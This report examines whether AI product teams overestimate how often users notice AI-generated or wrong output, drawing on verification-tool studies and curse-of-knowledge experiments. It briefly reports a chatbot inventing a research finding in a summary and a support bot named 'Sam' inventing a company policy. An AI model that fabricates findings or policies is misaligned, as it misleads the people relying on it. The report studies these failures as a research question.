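# Do AI developers overestimate how well users recognise AI-generated or unreliable output?

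## What developers have to predict about their users

Developers of generative AI products have to guess how often users will notice output that is confidently worded but wrong. A team adding a question-answering assistant to its software, for example, can put a line of small grey type under each answer saying that the assistant can make mistakes, or it can stop users and ask them to check the answer before they copy or act on it. The footer is easy to add and interrupts nobody, while the check slows everyone down, including users whose answer was right. The footer is probably enough if most users will spot a wrong answer on their own, but probably not if few will. The team may never have measured how many do, and psychology gives a reason to expect its guess to be too high, since people who know something tend to overestimate how visible it is to people who don't.

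Developers can warn users that output may be wrong or give them a way to check it. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, a page of design guidance that uses another company's chatbot as its example, shows a disclaimer from February 2024 reading "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested similar options on 477 people, who used an AI health assistant that gave them false information. Some saw no means of checking, some saw a small warning icon, some had an optional button for checking the answer, and some had to press the button to continue. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. A team that had expected almost everyone to press it would have greatly overestimated how many users check.

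Interruptions can also burden users, so a team that believes its users will cope without them has a decent reason to choose the footer. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks and six chatbots with an obstacle built into every exchange. One chatbot blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once, and another hid the reply again after 15 seconds. All six raised workload and lengthened the task compared with an ordinary chatbot. The obstacles were meant to keep writers involved in their own text, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a simple confirmation box. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the measures that did most to stop people accepting bad AI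 advice were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

### Two kinds of recognition

"Recognising" AI output can mean two things. Source recognition is telling whether content came from AI or a person, and error recognition is noticing that a particular AI answer is wrong or unsupported. A user can succeed at either one and fail at the other.

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarise an academic paper that Illingworth had co-written. Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was actually a qualitative study of poetry workshops in Manchester and Bristol, and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth caught the invention as a co-author, but admits that the summary alone would have given no clue if the paper had been somebody else's. Other readers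 making the same request would have known that Claude wrote the summary, but would probably have believed the 27% figure.

The opposite case comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Fortune reported that customers had started getting logged out when they switched devices, and that an email signed "Sam" told them this was expected under a new login policy. There was no new policy, and Sam was an AI support bot. A customer who knew the real policy would have recognised the error but could still have taken Sam for a badly briefed employee.

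Experiments that test the same people on both skills also find that they recognise false content better than AI-generated content. Spitale and colleagues showed 697 respondents true and false tweets, some from real users and some from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. According to the summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, respondents were good at identifying false tweets, with scores of about 0.9, but could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those written by people. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, found a smaller difference with news fragments, some of them from later models. Accuracy was 58.4% on AI origin and 68.1% on fake content, where guessing would give about 50%. The difference between recognising AI text and recognising false content is clear enough, although judging a news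 item is somewhat different from catching a chatbot's mistake during a task.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, the same three researchers, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), explain why a study has to ask the two questions separately. A machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, but a test that offers only "real" and "fake" as answers treats it as if it were. Product teams can fall into the same confusion, because "disclosure" covers both notices that content or a conversation partner is AI and notices that AI output may be wrong. A label saying "made by AI" might have helped Sam's correspondents, but Illingworth already knew AI was involved.

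### The prediction gap

The prediction gap is the share of users a developer expects to recognise AI-generated or unreliable output, minus the share who do. The gap is positive if the developer overestimated how many users would recognise it, and negative if they underestimated. For a product that gives many answers, counting errors is easier than counting people, and the gap can be calculated the same way from the share of errors that users recognise.

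Suppose an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers a day and 4% of them, or 40,000, are wrong. The team expects users to notice 60% of the errors, so it plans for 16,000 to pass unnoticed. If users notice only 20%, 32,000 pass unnoticed. The prediction gap is 40 percentage points, and multiplying it by the 40,000 errors gives the 16,000 that the team did not plan for.

Whether a gap of that size matters depends on the point at which the team would have chosen a different design. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team would accept the footer if fewer than 20,000 errors a day went unnoticed, which requires users to notice more than half of all errors. The team guessed that users would notice 60%, but they noticed only 20%, so it chose the wrong design. If the team had guessed 90% and users had noticed 70%, it would still have been 20 points too optimistic, but the footer would have met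 its standard.

A check on every answer interrupts users 960,000 times a day when the answer is correct, which is 24 such interruptions for each wrong answer.

It would also help to know what "noticed" means. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three steps that studies often run together: skepticism, which is suspecting that an answer may be wrong; verification, which is checking it; and reliance, which is acting on it. People can suspect an answer and never check it, or check it and still miss the error. Losses at each step add up quickly. If 60% of the users who meet a wrong answer suspect it, 60% of those check, and 60% of the checks succeed, only about 22% of users have found the error. A developer who pictures the suspicion and forgets the rest will expect 60%. (These figures are invented too, and some users will simply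 know the right answer without checking anything.)

### Measuring recognition

Two rates together describe how well people recognise something. For source recognition, the hit rate is the share of AI items that people correctly call AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human items that they wrongly call AI. Both are needed because somebody who calls everything AI has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing AI items from human ones. Accuracy alone can hide this failure. About 98% of the fragments in *Can Humans Tell?* came from machines, so a participant who answered "machine" every time would have been right about 98% of the time.

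The same two rates can measure how well users recognise errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted mistakes. The experts caught 44% of the mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, users in the invented example would catch 17,600 wrong answers a day but doubt 96,000 right ones, so only about 15% of their suspicions would be justified. They would get little reward for being suspicious, and a team that looked only at the hit rate would miss the problem.

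Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants learned after each judgement whether they had been right. Their overall confidence was much the same as the other participants', but they were confident mainly when they were correct. This matters for products because users who are wrong but certain have no doubt to prompt them to check. Calibration matters for developers too, because a team that is certain of its 60% prediction is unlikely to pay for a study to test it.

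Overreliance means acting on wrong AI output that one should have rejected or checked. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer who distrusts an assistant but pastes in its insecure code anyway to save time has overrelied on it. Underreliance means ignoring output that would have helped. A very insistent warning can push users from overreliance into underreliance.

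### Why a guess might run high

Two psychological biases could raise a developer's estimate of what users will notice. The curse of knowledge is the failure to set aside what one knows when judging what less informed people know or will notice. An engineer who has spent months reading failed answers knows that an oddly precise statistic is a bad sign, and may think the 27% in Illingworth's summary will look suspicious to users too. The illusion of transparency is the tendency to overestimate how well others can read one's thoughts, feelings or intentions. A designer who adds a grey footer to urge users to check the answer may assume that they take it that way. Laboratory experiments have found both biases in other settings, which is some reason to look for them among people who build AI but doesn't prove that they are there.

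Even unbiased developers can overestimate how often users notice AI errors. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams, asks how hard it is for users to detect the AI's mistakes, and suggests finding out through systematic measurement, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and user feedback. But users cannot report errors they never noticed, so a team that learns about errors mainly from complaints may conclude that users notice most of them.

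Estimates of how well users recognise errors also go out of date. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as AI systems grow more capable, because the output looks more convincing. If that is right, a recognition rate that a team honestly measured on last year's model may already be too high for this year's.

"Developer" here means the engineers, designers and product managers who build a product, and the companies that set their policies. They do different parts of the work and know different things. Microsoft's framework assigns risk assessment to product managers, engineers and user researchers, and the design of countermeasures to designers, engineers and product managers. Mozilla's *Disclaimer*, a ticket in the bug tracker of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, is a request for the wording of an "Assistant can make mistakes" notice, so that users "know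 that the mode is not perfect". Whoever filed it could not find any official text and called in the design and content teams. Several people may share the guess about users behind a notice like that, or nobody may have made one. A company policy is even harder to interpret, because it shows what its writers expected of users only if they wrote that down.

### Two claims to test separately

The title question rests on two claims: that users recognise less AI-generated or unreliable output than is needed, and that developers expect them to recognise more than they do. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

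The invented example shows why. If the team had expected users to notice 20% of errors and they did, the prediction gap would be zero, but 32,000 errors a day would still get through. The team would know that its users were missing far too many errors. If instead the team behind an assistant that suggests film titles expects users to notice 99% of errors and they notice 90%, it has overestimated its users, but it is hard to see what harm follows.

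To test how well users recognise AI-generated or unreliable output, researchers need items whose origin or correctness they already know, a count of what users notice, and a standard for how much is enough. That standard has to depend on the stakes, because users need to catch errors in drug doses more reliably than errors in film titles. To test whether developers overestimate users, researchers need developers to forecast, before the results are in, how well the same users will do on the same items.

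A product's design doesn't reliably show what its developers expect of users. A team might put a disclosure in a small footer because it thinks users will manage with that. But it could also expect hardly anyone to read the footer, and choose it because interruptions annoy customers or because, as Blanchard and colleagues note, disclosure may serve to limit an organisation's liability.

Some developers expect little from footer warnings. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that a single sentence at the bottom of the page was not nearly enough to protect people from ChatGPT's errors, and proposed tips inside the conversation instead. Microsoft tells product builders that people typically accept wrong output because the system's design makes errors hard to spot. These two examples don't show what most teams believe, but they do show that not everyone who builds AI thinks its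 mistakes are obvious.

Blanchard and colleagues also advise organisations to be cautious about assuming that users will be skeptical, or will check, just because they have been warned. This advice suggests that some organisations do assume it. We would need to study developers to find out how many do, and by how much they overestimate their users.

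## Laboratory experiments on judging what others will notice

Psychologists and economists have run experiments in which people predict what others will notice, and then compared the predictions with what others did notice. The participants were mostly students, and they dealt with puzzles, songs and lies instead of AI output. But the experimenters could control who knew the answer before predicting, so they could see how much of the gap between prediction and result came from knowing it.

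### Spotting the change between two pictures

A developer who knows where a model's answer goes wrong has to imagine reading it without that knowledge. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, put 66 business students at Carnegie Mellon University in a similar position. The students watched three 20-second clips, each alternating between two nearly identical pictures separated by a brief white flash. The pictures differed in one detail, such as a helicopter's shadow that was missing from one of them. Most people struggle to find such a change, but it is obvious once somebody points it out.

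For each clip, the students predicted what percentage of classmates who did not know the difference would spot it. A prediction within 2 percentage points of the true figure earned $10, one 3 to 5 points off earned $5, and anything worse earned nothing. Each student watched one clip without help and another after reading what the difference was. For the remaining clip, they could pay to learn the difference.

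Only 13 of the 66 students, or 20%, found the change without help. The predictions depended heavily on what the students knew:

| Students making the prediction | Average prediction | Prediction gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Watched without help (66) | 30.1% | 10 |
| – of these, missed the change (53) | 21.9% | 2 |
| – of these, found the change (13) | 63.4% | 43 |
| Read what the change was (66) | 58.2% | 38 |
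| Could buy the answer but declined (47) | 34.6% | 15 |
| Bought the answer (19) | 55.4% | 35 |

Reading one sentence about the change nearly doubled the average prediction, from 30.1% to 58.2%. The comparison is strong because every student made predictions both with and without the answer, and the experimenters rotated which clip came with it. Having the answer also lowered the students' average earnings, from $1.21 on the clip they watched without help to $0.45 on the clip that came with the answer.

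The 13 students who found the change themselves overestimated how many classmates would find it at least as much as the students who had read the answer did, even though they had just experienced how hard the search was. The estimates of the 53 who missed the change were only about 2 points too high, so nearly all of the overestimate among students without help came from those 13. If AI developers are like them, an engineer who had to hunt for a model's mistake may still think that users will see it.

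Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that those 13 may have made high predictions for another reason. People tend to assume that others behave as they do, so someone who succeeds at a task will expect others to succeed too. Thirteen people is also a very small sample. The students who read the answer are better evidence that knowledge itself raises predictions, because they didn't have to succeed at the task to learn it.

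### Paying for knowledge that makes predictions worse

People could avoid this bias by refusing to learn the answer before they predict, but many don't know that learning it would hurt their predictions. For one of the three clips, each student got a sealed envelope containing the answer and would lose a $0.50 bonus by opening it. Nineteen of the 66 students (29%) opened it, and none of them earned anything for the prediction that followed. The 47 who left it sealed earned an average of $1.49.

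The order of the clips complicates this result. Among students who had this choice on their last clip, those who opened the envelope predicted 41.8%, slightly better than the 49.8% predicted by those who didn't. Loewenstein and colleagues thought these students might have learned to correct for the bias. But only 4.8% of students who faced the choice on their first clip paid, compared with 40% of the others, so experience may also have made the answer seem more worth buying.

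A separate experiment in the same paper tested whom people would trust to make such a prediction. Fourteen students tried to solve a puzzle that needed a flash of insight, and 99 others predicted how long one of them would take. The solvers spent 422 seconds on average, and eight of them ran out of time at ten minutes. Predictors who did not know the solution guessed 281 seconds, and those who knew it guessed 216. Predictors earned nothing if their guess was too high, so caution may have lowered everyone's guesses, but that doesn't explain why those who knew the solution guessed lower than those who didn't.

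Another 53 students then chose whether to share the earnings of an informed predictor or an uninformed one. Thirty-three of them (62%) chose an informed predictor, although the informed predictors earned less on average ($1.46 against $1.77). Neither the majority nor the difference in earnings was statistically significant. Companies often face a similar choice when they decide whom to ask how obvious a model's failures are. The engineer who knows those failures best is a natural person to ask, but could be among the worst placed to answer. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study by Hinds (1999) in which experts in using a telephone headset were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long novices would take to learn to use it.

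### How far knowledge pulls a prediction

An earlier experiment offers a way to measure the size of the bias. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) gave 51 students at the Wharton business school financial reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students later read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, and guessed the first group's average prediction for each company. The first group had never seen the actual earnings, so knowing them was no help in guessing what that group had predicted, but the second group's guesses still shifted towards the actual earnings.

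Camerer and colleagues use one of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, to suggest how this might happen. Its earnings rose from $3.37 to $3.66. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably matter less in 1980. Readers who know that earnings rose by about 30 cents can easily think this remark made the rise predictable, but others have no particular reason to pick it out. Knowing the answer changes which clues look important, so an engineer reading a chatbot's mistake for the tenth time could likewise overestimate how obvious it is to users.

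Students who had not seen the actual earnings also guessed the first group's predictions, and they showed no consistent bias, so the other students' bias came from seeing the earnings rather than from the difficulty of the task.

Camerer and colleagues describe the bias as a weighted average:

informed prediction = w × (judgement with the extra information) + (1 − w) × (judgement without it)

The weight w measures how much a person's prediction depends on knowledge the others don't have. If w is 0, the person sets that knowledge aside completely, and if w is 1, the person acts as if everybody had it.

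The same formula fits the picture experiment with one adjustment. If everybody knew what the change was, 100% of the students would spot it, so the formula becomes:

prediction = w × 100% + (1 − w) × uninformed guess

Substituting the average predictions gives 58.2 = 100w + 30.1(1 − w), so w = 28.1 ÷ 69.9, or about 0.40. This calculation is only an illustration. Loewenstein and colleagues did not estimate w, and the result depends on the starting point. The uninformed guess of 30.1% was already too high, and replacing it with the true rate of 20% raises w to about 0.48.

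Even so, the formula implies that knowledge inflates predictions most for the errors that fewest users would notice, because the overestimate it adds is w × (100% − uninformed guess). Suppose that w is always 0.40 and that an outsider's guess would be correct. For an error that 90% of users notice, an informed developer would predict 94%, only 4 points too high. For an error that 5% notice, the developer would predict 43%, 38 points too high. Developers would therefore be most wrong about the errors that most need a warning. Nobody has shown that w is constant, and it may well differ between obvious and subtle errors.

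In the invented example from the previous section, users noticed 20% of errors. If w is 0.40, a developer who would otherwise have guessed 20% predicts 52%, just above the 50% the team required to choose the footer.

### Songs, sarcasm and lies

People also overestimate how well others will understand what they mean to communicate. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS*, the tappers predicted that listeners would name half of the songs, but they named only three out of 120 (2.5%). The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only the taps. Knowing the song may not explain the whole gap, however, because someone who had never heard it might also overestimate how many songs listeners would name.

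Written messages have a similar problem. Kruger and colleagues' *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments and concludes that people tend to think they communicate over email more effectively than they do. Emotion and tone are hard to convey without gesture or intonation, but writers "hear" their message in the intended voice. The last two experiments suggested that this overconfidence arises because people find it hard to leave their own perspective. In research at Chatham University, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, readers of emails and texts often took a friendly joke as an insult, or missed the sarcasm and read a jibe as praise. This confirms that sarcasm gets lost in writing, but of the two, only Kruger and colleagues' research compared what writers expected with what happened.

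In *The illusion of transparency* (1998), Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec report that people trying to hide a lie overestimated how easily others could detect it. The psychology site You Are Not So Smart (2010) describes one version of the experiment, in which an audience had to work out which of five speakers was lying. Half of the liars thought they had been caught, but only a quarter were. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so the audience did little better than chance.

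In another set of experiments, students tried to keep a straight face on camera while drinking from 15 cups of red liquid. They believed their disgust was more apparent than it was. Gilovich and colleagues also applied the idea to bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. If each witness hides some alarm but thinks it shows, the others' calm faces look genuine, and everyone may conclude that nothing is wrong.

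One explanation for the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how visible one's feelings are to others, is that people start from their own experience and adjust too little. A nervous liar knows that the audience can't feel this nervousness and so lowers the estimate of how visible it is, but not by enough. This implies that the illusion should be greatest for strong, clear feelings, because these put the starting point furthest from what an observer can see.

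The curse of knowledge could work in the same way, with people starting from an answer they know instead of a feeling. The weight w would then measure how much of that starting point remains after they adjust. But w only describes the size of an error, and other causes could produce the same value.

### Telling the two biases apart

Liars know that they are lying, so these results don't show whether feeling seen has any effect beyond that of the knowledge itself. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003), in *The illusion of transparency in negotiations*, separated the two effects. In their third study, 24 students negotiated in pairs over which psychology professors would move between two university campuses. Each negotiator had a confidential sheet showing how many points each professor was worth. Afterwards, each negotiator estimated how likely it was that their partner could identify the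 professors who mattered most and least to the negotiator.

Another 24 students each read one negotiator's instructions, watched a video of that person's negotiation, and made the same estimate. These observers knew the negotiator's preferences but had never had to keep them secret. If knowledge alone caused the overestimate, the two groups should have given similar answers. The negotiators' estimates averaged 64% and the observers' averaged 56%, a statistically reliable difference. The partners were right about 47% of the time, the average of the four rates in the paper.

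On average, the observers' estimates were about 9 points too high, and taking part in the negotiation added about 8 more. Van Boven and colleagues conclude that both biases were at work. But the 9 points are a rough estimate of the curse of knowledge, for two reasons. Observers overestimated reliably when they knew a seller's preferences but not when they knew a buyer's, and the study had no group of observers who knew neither side's preferences. Such observers might also have guessed too high, as the uninformed students did in the picture experiment.

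The curse of knowledge fits AI builders better when the question is whether users will notice an error, because the error is a fact about a text that the builder knows and the user doesn't, rather than something the builder feels or hides. The same applies to recognising AI-generated output, since a builder who knows that a voice is synthetic knows something the listener doesn't. Builders also seldom meet their users face to face. Van Boven and colleagues discuss a 1998 experiment by Vorauer and Claude in which participants only exchanged written notes. The participants overestimated how easily others could discern their goals, but no more than observers who had been told the goals did. Knowledge of the goals therefore seemed to account for the whole effect when people didn't meet face to face.

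The illusion of transparency is more relevant to warnings, because a warning expresses somebody's intention. Trying hard to be understood doesn't protect people from the illusion. In the second study by Van Boven and colleagues, 240 business students took part in six-person negotiations after a course that stressed the value of telling others what they wanted. By the end, the central negotiator in each group still overestimated how many of the other five could correctly rank most of that negotiator's priorities.

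People can overestimate how much attention others pay even to something in plain view. Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (2000), in *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment*, asked people to wear a T-shirt with a flattering or embarrassing picture. The wearers overestimated how many observers could recall the shirt. Designers may similarly overestimate how many users notice a label they have spent a week placing, although a label is less personal than a shirt.

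None of these tasks exactly reproduces a developer's position. The students in the picture experiment knew which detail had changed, while a developer choosing a footer usually knows what kinds of mistake a model makes but not which one a particular user will see. This could make the curse of knowledge weaker in developers. The students were also predicting how their own classmates would perform, whereas developers often have to make predictions about people whose education and habits are quite unlike their own. That could make developers' predictions worse for reasons unrelated to the curse of knowledge.

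### When knowing the answer helps

Knowing the answer to a question sometimes helps people predict whether others will know it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research by Hoch and Loewenstein (1989) that found a difference between insight problems and trivia questions. The solution to an insight problem looks obvious afterwards, so it is easy to underestimate how hard it was to find. The answer to a trivia question can be surprising, which is a useful sign that few other people will know it. For example, somebody who guesses the wrong capital for a country and then learns the right one may realise that most people would get it wrong.

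Some AI errors, such as a summary that contradicts its own first paragraph, are like the missing shadow in that they seem impossible to overlook once somebody has pointed them out. Others, such as a wrong date for an obscure treaty, are more like trivia. A developer who has to look up the correct date may realise that users won't know it either. If so, developers would overestimate users more on the first kind of error than on the second, but this prediction is inferred from experiments with puzzles and quizzes.

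The bias persists with trivia questions. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, asked 131 students to answer 40 trivia questions, showed them the correct answers, and had them estimate what percentage of other students would know each one without studying it. A separate group of 100 students had answered an average of 44% correctly. The estimates averaged 53% in the first round and 57% by the third, when participants had learned most of the answers. The gap between the estimates and the actual score therefore grew from about 9 points to about 12 (13 if calculated from the rounded averages). This is still far smaller than the 38-point gap in the picture experiment.

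In a second experiment, students saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. Their overestimates grew across the rounds for that half alone, which showed that learning the answers was responsible. But seeing the answers also made students better at telling which questions others would find easy and which hard. A developer could likewise be right that users will catch one error more often than another, and still overestimate how often they will catch each.

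But the more often students went over the questions, the worse they became at telling easy ones from hard ones. Tullis and Feder suggest that people normally judge how hard a question is for others by how hard they find it themselves. If it takes them ten seconds of thought, it is probably hard for others too. Once they have learned all the answers, every question feels easy, so they can no longer judge difficulty this way.

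This explanation differs from the idea that people rely too heavily on their own experience and adjust too little. In these experiments, students relied less on their own experience as they learned, but they had nothing better to use instead. When Tullis and Feder stopped making students answer each question before estimating, the overestimates no longer grew, but students still gave higher estimates for questions whose answers they could see. Across the experiments, reducing people's reliance on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate. If AI developers have the same problem, telling them to think like a beginner won't help much, because they no longer have a beginner's reactions to draw on.

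### Feedback, markets and warnings

Experiments have produced mixed results on how well feedback about what other people actually noticed reduces bias. Camerer and colleagues told 13 business students the correct figure after every guess and found them no less biased than 19 students who got no feedback. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

In the market version of the experiment, students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, and their judgements were about half as biased as those of students working alone. The less biased traders seemed to know that they were less biased and traded slightly more often, so their views had more influence on prices. Few product teams have anything comparable to this market for correcting their judgements.

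Loewenstein and colleagues tested feedback differently, by asking 59 students to choose repeatedly between the earnings of two groups who had predicted what percentage of people would spot a change in pictures. One group had been told the change and the other had not. Choosing an informed predictor cost 10 cents. From the third round on, the students learned the actual percentage after each choice. The share choosing an informed predictor fell from 34% in the fourth round to 19% in the sixth. The students were learning to avoid informed predictors, but the experiment didn't test whether their own predictions would have improved.

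Camerer had found a similar pattern in a small preliminary study in 1992. He auctioned the harmful information to 18 people, and most were willing to pay for it at first, but very few were after the fourth round. A product team might therefore learn fairly quickly to ask outsiders or run a user test, even if its own guesses stay too high.

Warning people about the bias appears to do little. Tullis and Feder cite a 1996 study by Pohl and Hell in which explicit warnings failed to reduce it, and a 1995 study by Kennedy in which rewards and penalties failed to reduce similar biases in accounting decisions. They also cite a 2020 paper by Damen's group as evidence that asking people to consider the other person's point of view doesn't help. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues had earlier set out to test such instructions in *The Curse of Knowing*, along with repeating a 1994 experiment by Keysar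 on how inside information distorts people's judgement of an uninformed reader.

Changing the question might work better than adding a warning. Loewenstein and colleagues always asked how many people would succeed. One of their reviewers suggested asking how many would fail, which the researchers left for others to test. A team that has to write down how many users will miss an error may think harder about how that could happen.

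## Studies of experts and AI builders predicting users

No published study appears to have asked AI developers to predict how many users would recognise AI-generated or wrong output, and then compared those predictions with what users did. Companies may have done this privately, but the public evidence on whether developers overestimate users is indirect. It comes from studies that test experts' predictions in fields other than AI, and from studies of people who build AI, who are rarely asked to predict anything.

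### Experts predicting novices, customers and readers

In Hinds's 1999 research, experts were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long novices would take to do a task. This is fairly close to a developer's situation, because the experts had real expertise. In a second study, Hinds varied people's expertise instead of recruiting people who already had it, and those with more expertise again predicted worse. Techniques intended to stop them underestimating the time didn't help. An AI company might therefore get a better estimate from someone who joined last month than from the engineer who built the feature, although predicting how long a task takes differs from predicting whether people will notice a mistake.

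In *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences*, Hattula and colleagues (2015) found that when experienced marketing managers took the consumer's perspective, their predictions followed their own tastes more closely and they became less likely to use market research. Explicitly telling them to set their own preferences aside reduced the problem, a more encouraging result than Hinds's. This may be because a manager can put aside a liking for a product more easily than an expert can forget how something works. If so, an engineer who knows where an answer is wrong is more like Hinds's experts than these managers.

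Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication*, found the bias in judgements about what people see in a chart. Participants heard a story about political events, then looked at a graph of polling data in which the story made one pattern stand out. When they predicted what people who had not heard the story would notice, they tended to pick the same pattern, even though the researchers had told them to ignore what they knew. The participants were not experts, but a few minutes of background was enough to distort their predictions. A designer who knows why a label is on the screen could similarly overestimate how noticeable it is to users.

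### What builders write for users

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied people much closer to AI development, 194 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning. Among students on the course, 63% had internship, research or work experience in data science, and 51% had it in software engineering. In a task that took about eight hours, the students wrote explanations for an imaginary device that screens people with diabetes for an eye disease. The explanations were for the nurses or volunteers who would operate the device and the patients who would receive its results.

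The researchers judged that readers without machine learning expertise would probably be unable to understand 88% of the solutions. Almost half of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of an eye image without saying what the highlighting meant. Many used terms such as "confusion matrix", a table of a model's right and wrong answers, when a nurse would want to know how often the device misses the disease. One student printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge of the image had contributed to the result.

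Many of the students knew that they were failing to explain things clearly, so this is not a clear case of the curse of knowledge, even though the explanations presumably made sense to the people who wrote them. In the first of two experiments, the students assessed whether their own work met a written policy. They often claimed to have met requirements that they obviously hadn't, but many admitted that they did not know how to meet the requirement for accessible language. Almost all described difficulty writing clearly. Developers who know that users won't understand an explanation are not overestimating those users.

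In the second experiment, unlike in the first, the students' grades depended on following the policy, which helps to separate inability from lack of effort. They met more of its requirements, such as describing the device's limitations, but readers still tended to need machine-learning expertise to understand their explanations. If laziness had been the main cause, grading should have led to clearer writing. Some students may still have thought the work beneath them, since one argued that engineers should spend more time on "actual systems" than on documentation.

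No nurse or patient read the explanations, so the study provides limited evidence about users. Nahar and colleagues had interviewed medical professionals and patients, so they knew more about these readers than the students did, but they too were predicting what readers would understand. They acknowledge that their backgrounds may have made them harsher than the average user. The students lacked the access to doctors that a company team might have.

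### Builders who misread AI themselves

The curse of knowledge can only affect builders who know that an answer is wrong, and some builders misread AI output themselves. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues which found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, which are meant to show how a model reaches its results. It also cites Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of one common kind of explanation did not consistently match the assumptions behind it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI practitioners, also reports that they sometimes misuse tools for checking AI systems or misinterpret the results.

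Builders may overestimate how obvious an error is to users because they have already seen it, but if they miss the error themselves, they will underestimate how many wrong answers the product gives. Either mistake can lead a team to choose too weak a warning. Better testing of the model would correct the error count, but only a test with users would show how many of those errors they notice.

Knowing about AI doesn't prevent overreliance. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises research in which people relied too heavily on an AI system's output and misread what it meant, even when they knew how such systems work. Ehsan and colleagues, who later published this research as *The Who in XAI* (2024), compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups trusted numerical explanations too much. Those with a background in AI tended to assume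 that the numbers would help them diagnose problems, whereas the others took them as a sign of intelligence. A builder's own reaction to an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how users will read it, even when both trust it too much.

AI users also misjudge their own performance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which 246 people used AI to solve 20 reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. People who perform badly usually overestimate themselves more, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that this pattern did not hold for people using AI, and that those who knew more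 about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

If builders resemble these AI-literate users, they may overestimate how many AI errors they catch themselves, and so start from too high a figure when they estimate how many users will catch. When they estimate how well users recognise AI text, they may start from a skill that their users lack. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that frequent users of AI are very good at spotting AI text, while other people do little better than chance. Neither finding shows that builders judge users by their own ability.

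Research on what practitioners assume about users is at an early stage. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) proposes a survey and interviews about how people who build AI think about harm, but reports no results from them. It cites earlier research, co-written by De Miguel Velazquez, which found that 69% of real-world AI harms arose when people interacted with AI. It also describes teaching ethics at a prominent AI organisation, where some practitioners worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about overreliance or bias. People with such different concerns may also differ in how much they expect users to notice, and some may never have considered it.

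### Other reasons for a weak warning

The third-person effect is the belief that other people are more easily fooled or influenced than oneself. *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (Davison, 1983) described it for persuasive messages in the mass media. Applied to AI, it implies that builders would think users are worse than themselves at recognising errors. Builders could believe this and still overestimate users. For example, a builder might expect to catch 95% of errors and expect users to catch 60%, when users really catch 20%, which is an overestimate of 40 percentage points. Researchers who asked only whether users are easier to fool than builders would miss the overestimate, so they need to ask for percentages.

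A company might give weak warnings even if it judges its users correctly, because it fears losing customers to a rival whose product doesn't interrupt them. But commercial incentives can also change what people believe, since it is more comfortable to think that users will cope than to admit that the product will mislead them. The team would then sincerely overestimate its users, for a reason that has little to do with knowing the answer.

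A company mainly worried about liability needs to be able to prove that it displayed a warning, and cares less about whether anybody read it. We would therefore expect such companies to use the same standard notice whether their products' errors are obvious or nearly invisible. If warnings instead followed teams' estimates of what users notice, they would be more prominent where errors are harder to spot.

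Developers may also believe that checking is the user's job. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that the developers it studied wanted to prevent harm, but left the main responsibility with users once they felt they had taken what measures they could. A developer with this view doesn't need to estimate how many users will notice an error, because they are deciding based on what users should do. The study predates today's chatbots, but a notice telling users to check important information is consistent with the same attitude.

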